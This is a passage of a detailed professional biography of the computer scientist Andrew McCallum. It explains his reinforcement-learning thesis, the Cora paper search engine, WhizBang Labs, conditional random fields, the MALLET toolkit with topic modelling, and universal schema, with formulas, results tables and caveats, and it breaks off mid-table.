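# Andrew McCallum: a professional biography

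## Education and industry research, 1985 to 2002: Cora and WhizBang Labs

Andrew McCallum is an American computer scientist and a Distinguished Professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. He works on machine learning for text, in which programs learn from examples how to sort documents and extract facts from them. He also created OpenReview, a website where scientific conferences run their peer review. In his *Current Bio-sketch*, McCallum reports more than 300 papers and 70,000 citations.

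Much of that work concerns information extraction, which means turning free text into structured records. Suppose a web page carries the line "Riverside Dairy seeks a quality inspector in Provo". A jobs database needs three entries from it: the title, the employer and the place. One way to get them is sequence labelling, in which a program gives each word in the sentence a label:

| Riverside | Dairy | seeks | a | quality | inspector | in | Provo |
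|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| employer | employer | other | other | title | title | other | place |

Neighbouring words with the same label then become one field of the record. Few words can be labelled without looking at the words around them, since "Riverside" could just as well be a town. Labelling is also only part of the task, which McCallum divided into five steps in a 2005 article, *Distilling Structured Data from Unstructured Text*: find where each phrase begins and ends, decide what kind of thing it names, link the phrases that belong to one record, put the values into a standard form, and remove duplicates.

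### Education and the thesis

McCallum earned a BA in computer science at Dartmouth College, where he studied from 1985 to 1989. He then spent a year in Oregon working on programs that learn to diagnose diseases, as he recounts in *Bio from preface to Ph.D. thesis*. In 1990 he entered the PhD program at the University of Rochester. His adviser there was Dana Ballard, who worked on vision in people and machines.

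McCallum's 1995 dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning with Selective Perception and Hidden State*, is about machine learning in which a program, called an agent, tries out actions and receives a numerical reward after each one. The agent must learn by trial and error which actions earn the most over time. McCallum studied what such an agent should look at and remember. Its sensors may deliver far more detail than it can use, such as the colour of every truck on a road. It also cannot see behind itself while it looks ahead, so two situations that call for opposite actions may look identical. McCallum called these problems "too many distinctions" and "too few distinctions", and observed that an agent often has both at once. Selective attention helps the agent ignore excess detail, while short-term memory helps it tell apart situations that look the same.

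U-Tree, the last of the dissertation's four algorithms, handles both with one structure, a tree. The program logs its actions, observations and rewards, and begins by treating all situations as the same. It then tests possible distinctions, such as whether there is a truck ahead now or whether there was one in the left lane two glances ago, by sorting the log according to each. If a statistical test shows that the sorted groups led to different rewards, the distinction becomes a new branch in the tree. Otherwise the program continues to ignore it.

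*Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning* tested this on a simulated four-lane highway full of slower and faster trucks. The agent could steer but not control its speed, and it could look along only one lane in one direction at a time. It lost 10 points for scraping a slow truck and 1 for each moment with a fast truck honking behind it, and it earned 0.1 for clear progress. The sensors could deliver over 2,500 different readings, and good driving sometimes required remembering three of them. A program that always remembered the last three would have faced 2,500³ combinations, more than 15 billion. U-Tree used 143 internal states and drove better than a set of rules that an expert had written in two hours. The reduction in states is the more telling result, because rules written in two hours are easy to beat. Ballard's foreword to the dissertation calls the method "overwhelmingly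 better" than its rivals on standard tests, though Ballard was McCallum's adviser. *Instance-Based State Identification for Reinforcement Learning* had made a narrower claim, that one of the earlier algorithms needed about a tenth as many training steps as several previous methods.

According to his *Bio-sketch while Vice President of Research & Development at WhizBang Labs*, McCallum worked on statistical methods for text from 1996 on. He began during a postdoctoral fellowship at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where he worked with Sebastian Thrun on intelligent control of office space and with Tom Mitchell on WebKB, a project to build a knowledge base (a database of entities and the relations between them) from web pages. *Learning to Construct Knowledge Bases from the World Wide Web* (Craven, DiPasquo and colleagues, 2000), which McCallum co-wrote, describes a system that is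 given the classes and relations of interest, along with some regions of web text that people have labelled with them. The system learns from these to find further instances on other pages. The prototype covered university people, courses and research projects.

### Cora

McCallum next worked at Just Research, the Pittsburgh laboratory of the software company Justsystem. His *Curriculum Vitae* (McCallum, 2018) dates the job from January 1997 to December 1999. Wikipedia gives 1998 to 2000, but the CV is the more direct source. At Just Research he led the team that built Cora, a search engine for computer science papers, with Kamal Nigam, Kristie Seymore and Jason Rennie. *Automating the Construction of Internet Portals with Machine Learning* (McCallum, Nigam and colleagues, 2000) explains how Cora worked when it held about 50,000 papers.

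Finding the papers was the first job. Most pages on a computer science department's website concern courses, homework and admissions, so a crawler (a program that follows links from page to page) wastes most of its time if it takes every link in order. Here McCallum's thesis subject came back. The team treated each research paper as a reward and each link as an action, and gave every link a value:

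Q = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is 1 if the link leads directly to a paper and 0 otherwise, r₁ is defined the same way for the next link the crawler follows, and so on. The number γ, at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.5, a link to a single paper is worth 1, and a link to a page that links to the paper is worth 0.5. With γ = 0, only the direct link has any value.

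The team mapped the complete sites of four departments, 53,012 documents, and calculated the values of their links. It then trained a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each word as a separate piece of evidence for a class, to predict a link's value from the words around it. After training on three of the sites, the crawler found 75% of the papers on the fourth by following less than 16% of the links, while a crawler that took links in order had to follow 48%.

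Looking ahead contributed little to that saving. A version with γ = 0 did about as well over the whole run, although it took nearly three times as long to reach the first 28 papers. The article's claim that the reinforcement-learning crawler is twice as efficient as one that seeks only immediate reward comes from a different test. The target there was the one page about a company's officers on each of 26 corporate sites. On average, the forward-looking crawler followed 13% of the links to find it, and the immediate-reward crawler followed 27%. The size of this gap depended on how many ranges the forward-looking crawler sorted link values into. It followed 13% of the links with four ranges, 22% with three, and 27% with five, which was no improvement over the immediate-reward crawler.

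Cora converted each document to plain text and kept it if it had the section headings of a research paper. Then came the extraction proper. A paper's header runs together its title, authors, affiliations, dates and notes, in an order that varies within limits. To label the words, the team used a hidden Markov model (HMM), a model that describes how a chain of hidden labels generates the observed words. In its simplest form it has one set of probabilities for which label follows which, and another for which words each label produces. For words x and labels y, the probability of the whole is a product over all positions k:

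P(x, y) = ∏ P(yₖ | yₖ₋₁) · P(xₖ | yₖ)

The Viterbi algorithm, a standard procedure, finds the label sequence that makes this product largest without trying every sequence. McCallum notes in *Code* that Seymore wrote the code.

The team trained its models to label fifteen kinds of field, using 500 labelled headers for training and 407 others for testing. When the model treated every label as equally likely to follow every other, and so relied only on the words, it mislabelled 35.6% of the words. When it used the actual frequencies with which labels followed one another, the error fell to 7.9%. Most of that gain came from accounting for how long each kind of field tends to last, which by itself reduced the error to 10.7%.

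The team took some of its word statistics from 176 bibliography files on the web, which held 2.4 million words in which researchers had already marked titles, authors and dates for their own purposes. Pooling these with the labelled headers raised the error from 9.9% to 10.8%, presumably because the bibliography words far outnumbered the 23,557 words from real headers. A weighted mix of the two sources lowered the error to 7.9%. Allowing several states for one label, so that the model could treat a note at the top of a header differently from one at the bottom, gave the best result, 7.3%. The article's introduction reports this as 93% accuracy, an average across fields with very different error rates. The model mislabelled 2.1% of title words and 2.9% of author words, but 39.7% of the words in publication numbers. A second HMM split up the references at the end of each paper and mislabelled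 6.6% of their words.

Cora used a cruder method to match citations. It compared each new reference with existing groups of references by length and by the words in fields such as author and title. It added the reference to the best-matching group if the score passed a threshold, and started a new group if it did not. This step involved no learning, and McCallum and his co-authors report no accuracy for it. Pages showing a paper's incoming and outgoing references, which relied on this matching, drew 27% of page requests. Visitors made less use of the extracted fields, and only about 3% of queries restricted the search to a field such as author or title.

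Finally, Cora assigned each paper to one of 70 topics. Instead of labelling the hundreds of papers per topic that conventional training would have required, the team spent about 90 minutes choosing a few keywords for each topic and used keyword matches to give 12,657 papers rough first labels. They trained a naive Bayes classifier on these labels, used it to estimate topic probabilities for all the papers, retrained it on those estimates, and repeated the last two steps until the results settled. Where a narrow topic had too few papers for reliable word counts, the classifier also used word counts from the broader topic above it. Keyword matching alone put 46% of test papers in the right topic, and the full method 66%. Two human experts agreed with each other on 72%.

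That comparison overstates Cora's accuracy a little. The experts drew 625 papers at random and discarded 225 that fitted none of the topics, but Cora assigned a topic to every paper it held. By those proportions, Cora gave only about 42% of its papers the topic an expert would have chosen.

McCallum's CV describes Cora as a precursor of Google Scholar, which is fair in terms of function. CiteSeer, a search engine from the same years, also collected computer science papers and linked their citations, using handwritten heuristics for extraction. Cora differed in how many of its steps it learned from data. According to the CV, data sets from the project were still standard benchmarks more than a decade later.

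### Libbow and learning from unlabelled documents

In the same period McCallum wrote libbow, a free library of C code for statistical work on text. In *The 'Bow' Toolkit*, he dates it to 1996 and describes three programs built on it: Rainbow for classifying documents, Arrow for retrieving them and Crossbow for grouping them. He does not claim that the library is finished, free of bugs or well documented. A 2009 blog post, *Patches to Rainbow, the old text classifier that won't go away*, reported that finance papers from 2005 and 2007 had used Rainbow, which was last released in 2002. The post said Rainbow might still be the easiest text classifier to use, since it required no programming.

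The cycle of guessing labels and relearning that Cora used for its topics came out of McCallum's work with Nigam, Thrun and Mitchell. Statisticians call it expectation-maximization. In *Text Classification from Labeled and Unlabeled Documents using EM*, Nigam, McCallum and colleagues (1999) use an example to explain why unlabelled documents help. Suppose a few labelled pages show that "homework" marks the class of interest. Among thousands of unlabelled pages, those with "homework" also tend to contain "lecture", so "lecture" becomes evidence too, although no labelled page established it. In a test on newsgroup articles, ordinary training needed 2,000 labelled examples to reach 70% accuracy, while training with an additional 10,000 unlabelled articles needed only 600.

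Nigam and colleagues state that the method assumes documents fall into the statistical clusters the model expects, and that unlabelled data can make a classifier worse where they do not. The Cora team saw this kind of failure in extraction when it retrained its best header model with 5,000 unlabelled headers and the error rose from 7.3% to 10.9%. The retrained model predicted the words of headers better but labelled them worse, because the training procedure optimises only the prediction.

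### WhizBang Labs

In January 2000 McCallum joined WhizBang Labs, a company in Provo, Utah, that sold information extraction from the web. Robert Sherwin, Berkeley Geddes and Dallan Quass had founded it the year before. As vice president of research and development, McCallum set the research direction for the company, which his CV says had 170 people. He also ran its 30-person Pittsburgh office, led two software projects and joined sales visits to important customers. Cora moved to a WhizBang web address.

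The company's showpiece was FlipDog, a job-search site that opened in April 2000. It crawled employers' websites, extracted the vacancies and put them into a database, whereas other job sites charged employers to post vacancies. By mid-2001 it listed more than 600,000 jobs from more than 50,000 employers, according to Deseret News' *WhizBang! Labs has arsenal of experience in management team* (2001). Internet News' *TMP Worldwide Acquires FlipDog.com* (2001) put the listings of Monster.com, an established competitor, at about 434,000. Monster's owner, TMP Worldwide, bought FlipDog in May 2001, and Internet News judged that it wanted the technology more than the listings. FlipDog's address later redirected visitors to Monster's site, as Search Engine Watch reported in *Yahoo Confirms HotJobs Crawling*.

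WhizBang Labs did research while it developed products. In *Learning to Understand the Web*, Cohen, McCallum and Quass (2000) argued for building databases on specific topics from web pages, so that people could ask questions too complex for a general search engine. *A Flexible Learning System for Wrapping Tables and Lists in HTML Documents* describes a system, used daily at the company, that learned from examples how to extract data from a particular website's layout. McCallum also co-wrote the 2001 paper on conditional random fields while he worked there.

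The company failed commercially. In May 2002 Sherwin, its chief executive, announced in an interview for Deseret News' *WhizBang! to cease operations* that it would close. About 70 employees remained, along with more than 35 part-time interns, most of them in the Pittsburgh area. There had been several rounds of layoffs, and the sale of FlipDog had probably reduced the staff too, since the site had 75 workers of its own, according to Deseret News' *TMP Worldwide buys FlipDog*. Sherwin blamed customers' budget cuts, not the technology. "What we sell is very powerful, but it's also very expensive," he said.

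Inxight Software bought the technology that October. Gilbane's *Inxight acquires assets of WhizBang! Labs* (2002) describes software that crawled a company's website, recognised the pages with managers' biographies, extracted names, titles and previous employers, and joined them into database records. The Cora team had tested its crawler on a similar task involving company officers in 1998. KMWorld's *Far from simply search* reports that Intelliseek licensed the technology from Inxight. McCallum had by then left industry for the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where he became a research associate professor in September 2002.

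## Conditional random fields, 2001

McCallum's best-known paper comes from his time at WhizBang Labs. *Conditional Random Fields* (Lafferty, McCallum and Pereira, 2001) introduced the conditional random field (CRF), a model that scores whole label sequences given the observed words. It normalises once over all sequences, dividing their scores by the total so that they add up to 1 and can serve as probabilities. John Lafferty also worked at Carnegie Mellon, and Fernando Pereira at the University of Pennsylvania. The paper does not state who contributed what, and it lists the three names alphabetically, so their order does not show this either. UMass Amherst's *Andrew McCallum* describes him as "one of the pioneers" of the method, a claim about as strong as the record supports.

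### From the HMM to the MEMM

In its simplest form, the HMM that Cora relied on assumes that each word depends only on its own label. This causes trouble in named-entity recognition, the task of finding names in text and sorting them into categories such as people, places and organisations. Sutton and McCallum (2010), in *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields*, point out that many names in a new text never occurred in the training examples, so the word's identity doesn't help. A person would look at capital letters, word endings, neighbouring words and lists of known names.

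These clues overlap, which is a problem for an HMM. An HMM describes how labels generate the text, so it would have to represent how often capitals, endings and list entries occur together under each label. That is hard to model, and treating the clues as independent counts the same evidence twice. Suppose a capital letter multiplies the odds of the label "employer" by four, and appearing on a list of company names does the same. If every name on the list has a capital, the odds for a listed word should be multiplied by four, but a model that assumes independence multiplies them by sixteen.

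McCallum, Freitag and Pereira (2000), in *Maximum Entropy Markov Models for Information Extraction and Segmentation*, turned the model around. Their maximum entropy Markov model (MEMM) predicts each label from the previous label and the observed words. It takes the words as given and never has to explain them, so the clues may overlap freely. The probability of the next label is

P(yₜ | yₜ₋₁, x) = exp( Σₖ θₖ fₖ(yₜ₋₁, yₜ, x, t) ) / Zₜ

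Here x is the whole sequence of words and yₜ is the label at position t. Each feature fₖ is a test, usually worth 1 or 0, such as "the word at position t is capitalized and labeled 'employer'". The weight θₖ, learned from examples, sets how strongly that feature counts for or against the label. Zₜ is the sum of the numerator over every possible next label, so the probabilities add up to 1 at each step. In splitting lists of frequently asked questions into their parts, the MEMM had twice the HMM's precision (the share of its answers that are right) and higher recall (the share of the right answers that it finds).

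### Label bias and the CRF

A sequence model consists of states, in the simplest case one for each label, with transitions between them. Because of the division by Zₜ, the transitions out of a state in an MEMM compete only with one another, and all the probability that reaches the state must pass to its successors. A word can change how the state divides that probability but not the total it passes on, so if the state has only one successor, the word has no effect. Lafferty and colleagues named the resulting tendency to favour states with few successors label bias. They credit Léon Bottou, who had discussed the problem in a 1991 dissertation, and three other researchers with alerting them to it.

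The paper's example is a model that has to tell "rib" from "rob". The first letter, r, takes the model from the start into one of two paths, one for each word. Each path then has a single possible next state for the middle letter and one for the final b. Only the middle letter distinguishes the words, and the model is already on one path by the time it reads that letter.

Some made-up weights show what goes wrong. Let entering the "rib" path carry a weight of 0.4, perhaps because "rib" was a little more common in training, and entering the "rob" path a weight of 0. A middle letter that matches the path adds 2, and one that does not match subtracts 2. Now give the MEMM the input "rob". At the first step, the "rib" path receives

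e^0.4 / (e^0.4 + e^0) ≈ 0.60

At the second step, the letter o conflicts with that path and scores −2. But the path has only one possible next step, so the MEMM divides e^−2 by itself and gets 1, which leaves the wrong answer's probability at 0.60. The input "rib" would also produce 0.60, so this MEMM outputs "rib" for both inputs.

A CRF uses the same kind of features but postpones the division until it has scored the complete sequence. For a chain of labels, the formula is

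p(y | x) = exp( Σₜ Σₖ θₖ fₖ(yₜ₋₁, yₜ, x, t) ) / Z(x)

The symbols mean what they did before, with y standing for one complete candidate sequence of labels. The double sum adds up the weighted features at every position. Z(x) is the total of the same exponential over all possible label sequences for the words x. With the weights above and the input "rob", the "rib" path scores 0.4 − 2 = −1.6 and the "rob" path scores 0 + 2 = 2. The probability of the right answer is therefore

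e^2 / (e^2 + e^−1.6) ≈ 0.97

The penalty for the mismatched letter now counts because the model compares the two paths as wholes. No state has to pass on all the probability mass it receives, so later evidence can outweigh an early preference for one path.

Bottou had considered two other fixes. One is to redraw the model so that the paths separate only at the middle letter, which is easy for two short words but can make a large model grow enormously. The other is to begin with every state connected to every other and let training find the structure. This discards the designer's prior knowledge of the task, which Lafferty and colleagues considered too valuable in information extraction to give up.

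### What training costs

The forward-backward algorithm, which HMMs also use, computes Z(x) without listing every label sequence. A 20-word sentence with 45 possible tags per word has 45²⁰ sequences, about 10³³. The algorithm moves along the sentence and keeps, for each label, the combined score of all the sequences that end in that label at the current word, so each new word requires work on only 45 × 45 = 2,025 pairs of labels.

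Training a CRF is slow. Each round compares how often each feature occurs in the labelled examples with how often the current model predicts it, then adjusts the weights to narrow the difference. This requires a forward-backward pass through every training sentence. An MEMM needs only a sum over the labels at one position, and training an HMM on fully labelled data requires only counting. In Lafferty and colleagues' tests on artificial data, the CRF took about 500 rounds to converge and the MEMM about 100.

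When the training labels determine a CRF's states, the function that training maximises has a single peak, so training cannot get stuck at a lesser one. Yann LeCun and colleagues had already trained the parts of a sequence model jointly in 1998. Lafferty and colleagues accepted that this approach should also reduce label bias, but it did not guarantee a single peak. They believed the CRF was the first model to combine prediction from given words with normalisation over whole sequences.

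### The experiments of 2001

Lafferty and colleagues first generated words from a noisy version of the "rib" and "rob" network. Each state produced its proper letter 29 times out of 32 and a wrong one otherwise, so no model could get every word right. After training on 2,000 samples, the CRF had an error of 4.6% on 500 test samples in a typical run. The MEMM's error was 42%, not much better than chance.

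A second test used artificial sequences of five labels and 26 letters. Part of the data was first-order, with each label depending on the one before it, and part was second-order, with each label depending on the previous two. All the models were first-order, so they fitted the data less well as the second-order share grew. This imitates ordinary practice, since real text nearly always has longer dependencies than the model allows for. The CRF generally beat the MEMM, often by 10% to 20% in relative terms. The HMM also beat the MEMM, but the CRF typically beat the HMM when at least half of the mixture was second-order. Lafferty and colleagues report no such advantage on mostly first-order data, where the HMM was close to the process that generated the sequences. The MEMM did better than the CRF on some nearly pure first-order data, and they suspected this was because they had stopped training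 the CRF too early.

The only test on real language was part-of-speech tagging, in which a program labels each word as a noun, verb or one of 43 other types. The text was the Penn Treebank, a collection of 1.1 million hand-tagged words, with half used for training and half for testing. In one round the models used only the words themselves. In another, the MEMM and the CRF also used simple spelling features: whether the word began with a capital or a number, whether it contained a hyphen, and whether it had one of nine endings such as "-ing" or "-ogy".

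| Model | Error on all words | Same, with spelling features | Error on unseen words | Same, with spelling features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMM | 5.69% | not tested | 45.99% | not tested |
| MEMM | 6.37% | 4.81% | 54.61% | 26.99% |
| CRF | 5.55% | 4.27% | 48.05% | 23.76% |

Without spelling features, the CRF barely beat the HMM overall and did worse on words that had not occurred in training. The table gives no figures for an HMM with spelling features, so it does not show how much of the CRF's final lead over the HMM comes from the model and how much from those features.

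The MEMM is the better comparison for the CRF because it had the same features. Normalising over whole sequences removed about one in nine of the MEMM's errors when both models used spelling features, and about one in eight when neither did. Adding spelling features removed nearly one in four errors from either model, and an MEMM with them beat a CRF without them. They helped almost entirely on words not seen in training, which made up 5.45% of the text. On the remaining words, the figures imply that the CRF's error rate was about 3.1% with or without spelling features.

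The CRF's advantage on real text was consistent but far smaller than the "rib" and "rob" test might suggest. Most states in that test's network have only one successor, the worst case for an MEMM, whereas in English many parts of speech can follow any given one. Sutton and McCallum later gave another reason why the gap is often modest. They argue that label bias essentially means that later words provide no information about an earlier label, and that a designer can partly avoid this by including the next word among the features at each position.

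Slow training was the CRF's clear weakness. The MEMM with spelling features converged in about 100 iterations. When the team started the CRF from the MEMM's weights, it took another 1,000 iterations to converge. When they started it from zero, it had not converged after 2,000.

### Names in the news, 2003

At UMass Amherst, McCallum studied where the features should come from. *Early Results for Named Entity Recognition with Conditional Random Fields* describes McCallum and Li's entry in a 2003 competition to find the names of people, places, organisations and other things in news articles. The names included Yayuk Basuki, a person, and Cleveland, which is an organisation when it refers to a sports team.

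The usual approach was to write basic tests by hand and combine them in fixed patterns, for instance "this word has a capital and the next word is 'Inc'". With over 100,000 basic tests, this produces millions of features, most of them useless. McCallum and Li's program selected features automatically. It began with none, estimated how much each candidate would improve the model's fit to the labelled examples, added the best ones, retrained the model briefly and repeated the cycle. To keep the computation manageable, they estimated the gains only on words that the current model got wrong, and treated each of those words separately from its neighbours.

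They also built word lists automatically from the web. Given a few names from the training data, such as the golfer Arnold Palmer, their method looked for web pages that presented those names in a regular format, such as an HTML list, and collected the other entries. This could identify Tiger Woods as a name, which is hard to tell from the words alone.

The CRF reached an F1 score of 84.04 on the English test articles and 68.11 on the German ones. F1 combines precision and recall in a score out of 100. The German system had only five small word lists, because the web tool hardly supported languages other than English. On English, the program chose 6,423 features. A version with fixed patterns used about a million and scored 73.34, although McCallum and Li acknowledge that they had not tuned the patterns and that doing so would probably have helped. Training took about 12 hours on one ordinary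 processor. By then McCallum and Li had replaced the 2001 training algorithm with L-BFGS, a general optimisation method that other researchers had found much faster.

### The method's later use

In 2010 McCallum and Charles Sutton of the University of Edinburgh released an introduction to CRFs, and in 2012 they published the journal version, which is more than 100 pages long. The introduction shows how widely the method had spread. Researchers had used it to find protein names in biology abstracts, split Chinese text into words, predict the structure of proteins and extract citations from papers, as Cora had done with an HMM. In 2011 the International Conference on Machine Learning, where the CRF paper had first appeared, gave that paper its Test of Time award.

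The introduction also reports how long training took by then. With MALLET, software from McCallum's laboratory, training a three-label CRF to find noun phrases took 16 minutes on about 212,000 words. Training one for part-of-speech tagging, with 45 labels and about 912,000 words, took nearly four days. Sutton and McCallum had looked for faster training methods. In *Andrew McCallum*, a list of his publications, McCallum describes a 2007 method that trained a large CRF five times faster by dividing it into pieces. Sutton and McCallum's view is that choosing features carefully matters more for accuracy than choosing among models of this general type, which is consistent with the 2001 tagging results.

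That view helps explain what happened next, because neural networks learn their own features. The introduction had noted that a model with links between its outputs and good hand-made features can sometimes do without a neural network's hidden layers, but that harder problems would probably benefit from both the links and the hidden layers. *Insight Rumors* (2025) cites a well-known combination from 2016, in which Lample and colleagues joined a CRF to a bidirectional LSTM, a neural network that reads a sentence in both directions. The network scores the possible labels for each word, and the CRF, as the final layer, adds scores for pairs of neighbouring labels and selects the best complete sequence.

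Scores on the 2003 competition data have risen since McCallum and Li's 84.04. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026) lists 91.70 for a tagger built on BERT, a neural network first trained on large amounts of unlabelled text, and 93.64 for the best system in its comparison. GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, reached 89.97.

It is less clear that a CRF layer still improves networks of this kind. In *Inference Gap in Domain Expertise and Machine Intelligence in Named Entity Recognition*, Dey, Powell and colleagues (2025) tested several of them with and without one. The networks had to find medical and social consequences of opioid use, such as withdrawal or a lost job, in Reddit posts. The F1 scores in this study run from 0 to 1 and give credit for partial matches.

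| Network | F1 without CRF layer | F1 with CRF layer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-large | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| BERT-large | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| RoBERTaNER-large | 0.51 | 0.56 |

With only 278 test posts, the margins of error overlap, and Dey and colleagues conclude that the layer made little difference. GPT-4o, the best of the large language models they tried, scored 0.44 after seeing three worked examples for each post. Its margin of error also overlaps with DeBERTa-large's, and much stronger language models have come out since.

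A plain CRF can still beat a neural network when labelled text is scarce. For *Named Entity Recognition for the Kurdish Sorani Language*, Abdalla, Nabi and colleagues (2025) labelled 64,563 words and punctuation marks of Sorani news. Sorani has about 8 million speakers, but there was no earlier public data set for named entity recognition in the language. The CRF reached an F1 of 0.825, compared with 0.706 for models based on a bidirectional LSTM.

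Large language models are also now used to split references into authors, titles and dates, as Cora's second HMM did. Zhu, Colavizza and Romanello (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Reference Extraction and Parsing*, compared seven of them with GROBID, a widely used tool that they ran with a neural sequence labeller. On references from English journal articles, GROBID scored 0.86 and the best language model 0.75, but GROBID had been trained on closely related data. The best language model scored higher on mostly German social science papers (0.86 to GROBID's 0.69) and on mostly Italian references about the history of Venice (0.80 to 0.69). Zhu and colleagues recommend GROBID for tidy documents like those it was trained on, and language models for footnotes and mixed languages.

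## The UMass Amherst laboratory, MALLET and later research

McCallum came to UMass Amherst four months after WhizBang Labs announced that it would close. He spent a year as a research associate professor and became an associate professor in 2003. The university gave him tenure in 2007, according to its directory entry, and made him a full professor in 2009. He probably became a Distinguished Professor in 2018. A university profile that accompanied the award announced in UMass Amherst's *McCallum Named 2018-19 Spotlight Scholar* describes the appointment as recent.

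McCallum became director of the Information Extraction and Synthesis Laboratory (IESL) in fall 2009. He still held that post in July 2018, when, according to his CV, he was advising twelve PhD students and two postdocs. The laboratory mainly aims to build knowledge bases from text. Extracting information is not enough, because different people can share a name and one person can appear under several names. If two papers list "W. Li" as an author, a program has to decide whether they are the same person. In 2016 the group won an international US Patent Office competition on this problem, and the office put the method into use.

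The laboratory has studied science itself more than any other subject. In April 2006 McCallum's group launched Rexa, a website that continued the work of Cora. It covered people, grants and universities as well as papers, and the links between them. In 2009 McCallum started a series of workshops on building knowledge bases automatically, and the series became a conference in 2019.

### MALLET

McCallum began MALLET, the Machine Learning for Language Toolkit, in fall 2002. It is a free Java package that succeeded libbow, his earlier C library. Mimno's *Machine Learning with MALLET* traces the toolkit's purpose to commercial work at Just Research and WhizBang Labs and to indexing research papers for Cora and Rexa. These projects all needed programs that classify documents and extract facts from them. The US government was also interested in such programs, and MALLET's sponsors include the CIA,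 the National Security Agency and the National Science Foundation.

By 2018 MALLET had about 50,000 lines of code, of which McCallum had written more than 30,000. In *About Mallet*, David Mimno names twelve other contributors at UMass, including Charles Sutton and Wei Li, who worked with McCallum on CRFs. Fernando Pereira and Ryan McDonald contributed from the University of Pennsylvania. Mimno, who wrote the topic-model code and later moved to Cornell University, has maintained the package for more than a decade, concentrating on stability and small fixes. The *Group* page on MvnRepository, a directory of Java software, lists a release on March 12, 2026.

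MALLET starts every task by turning text into numbers. It splits "Call me Ishmael" into words, puts them in lower case and looks up each one in a numbered list, which might give 473, 3591 and 17. To classify a document, it uses only how often each number occurs and can discard the order. A user can train several kinds of classifier on the same files and compare them. One command in MALLET's *Quick Start* splits the documents at random into 90% for training and 10% for testing, and repeats this ten times.

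Sequence labelling uses word order, and MALLET can also add spelling features like those in the 2001 CRF paper. The package includes HMMs, MEMMs and CRFs, so researchers can repeat that paper's comparison of the three models on their own text without writing the algorithms themselves.

MALLET also includes topic models, which find groups of words that tend to occur together in a collection of documents. Unlike the other two tasks, topic modelling does not require examples that people have labelled. It is the part of MALLET that spread furthest outside computer science.

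### From a folder of documents to a list of topics

Graham, Weingart and Milligan (2012) wrote a tutorial for historians that takes a reader through a complete run. It starts with a folder of plain text files, each of which counts as one document. Two typed commands do the work:

```
bin/mallet import-dir --input texts --output texts.mallet --keep-sequence --remove-stopwords
bin/mallet train-topics --input texts.mallet --num-topics 20 --output-topic-keys topics.txt
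```

The first command combines the files into one and drops words such as "and" and "the", which are too common to be informative. The second looks for 20 topics and saves a list of the main words in each.

MALLET's usual topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which David Blei and colleagues developed in the early 2000s. LDA treats each topic as a collection of words and assumes that each word in a document was picked from one of several topics. People don't write this way, but the assumption defines the program's task, which is to infer from the words which topic each came from.

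It does so by Gibbs sampling. The program first assigns every word in every document to a topic at random. Then it goes through the words one at a time. For each, it sets aside the current assignment and works out how well each topic k would fit:

P(k) ∝ (n_dk + α) / (n_d + Kα) × (n_kw + β) / (n_k + Vβ)

The first fraction is roughly the share of the document's other words that belong to topic k, where n_d is the number of those words, n_dk is how many of them are in topic k, and K is the number of topics. The second is roughly this particular word's share of all the words in topic k across the whole collection, where n_k is the number of words in the topic, n_kw is how many of them are this word, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The small constants α and β keep a count of zero from ruling a topic out. The sign ∝ means that the program scales the results so that they add up to 1.

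For example, the program might be choosing a topic for the word "test" in a cricketer's biography. In this example, the counts are made up and the small constants are left out. Of the document's other 80 words, 60 are currently in a topic about cricket and 20 are in one about schools. "Test" makes up 3% of the cricket topic and 5% of the school topic. The cricket score is therefore 0.75 × 0.03 = 0.0225, and the school score is 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125. Scaled to add up to 100%, the chances are 64% for cricket and 36% for school. Cricket is more likely, even though "test" is more common in the school topic, because most of the document's other words are in the cricket topic. The program draws a topic at random with these odds, updates its counts and moves on to the next word.

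In the early passes, the topic assignments are nearly random. Over many passes, the program gradually groups words that occur in the same documents into the same topic, and the assignments stabilize. It does this without a dictionary or any other information about what the words mean.

Graham and colleagues ran MALLET on the sample files that come with it, and one of the resulting topics included "cricket", "Australian", "innings" and "batsman". It also included "acting" and "society", which have no obvious connection with the sport, and "hill", because one of the files is a biography of the cricketer Clem Hill. MALLET only numbers its topics, so a person has to read the words and decide that this topic is about cricket. MALLET also produces a file that gives the share of each topic in each document.

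The user has to choose the number of topics, and there is no correct number. MALLET's *Topic Modeling* describes the default of 10 as enough for a broad overview and suggests 200 to 400 for finer detail. Because the procedure is random, two runs on the same files give somewhat different lists.

### Civil War newspapers and opioid deaths

Historians were early users. Robert Nelson of the University of Richmond applied topic modelling to nearly 1,400 issues of the *Richmond Daily Dispatch* from 1861 to 1865, according to eCampus News' *"Mining the Dispatch" digital history project uses text-mining to analyze themes* (2012). Internet Scout's *Mining the Dispatch* names MALLET as one of the tools. Some scholars worried about how easy such work was. *Words Alone*, in the *Journal of Digital Humanities*, warns that topics are as messy and ambiguous as words, and that researchers should examine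 the underlying word counts before interpreting them.

In the medical study *TikTok is a valuable data source for tracking the opioid crisis*, Samori, Carpenter and colleagues (2026) asked whether comments on TikTok videos could help forecast US overdose deaths. Figures on these deaths arrive at least six months late. The team used LDA to find 200 topics in 569,581 comments on opioid-related videos and calculated how prominent each topic was each month. A standard forecasting model that used only past deaths from synthetic opioids was off by an average of 0.38 deaths per 100,000 people. Adding the most useful topic, with a delay of three months, reduced the error by 37%, to 0.24.

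Samori and colleagues tried five topics in this way. Three of them, all about recovery from addiction, improved the forecast by a statistically significant amount. They did not improve forecasts of deaths from heart attacks, which suggests that they carry information about opioids in particular. But the test covered only ten months, and the team had looked for topics that tracked the death rate in a period that included those months, so the improvement may well be smaller on new data.

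### Universal schema

A knowledge base has to record who did what, whereas a topic model shows only what a collection is about. Programs that extract relations traditionally worked from a fixed list, or schema, of relations such as "employs" and "was born in". Each relation needed either hand-labelled sentences or a database that already contained it. *Relation Extraction with Matrix Factorization and Universal Schemas* (2013) dropped the fixed list. Sebastian Riedel of University College London wrote the paper with Limin Yao, McCallum and Benjamin Marlin of UMass.

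Their universal schema combines the relations from existing databases with the wording of the text itself. It can be pictured as a large table with a row for each pair of entities and a column for each relation or phrase. An invented example shows the idea:

| Pair (X, Y) | Text: "X is a professor at Y" | Text: "X lectures at Y" | Text: "X sued Y" | Database: Y employs X |
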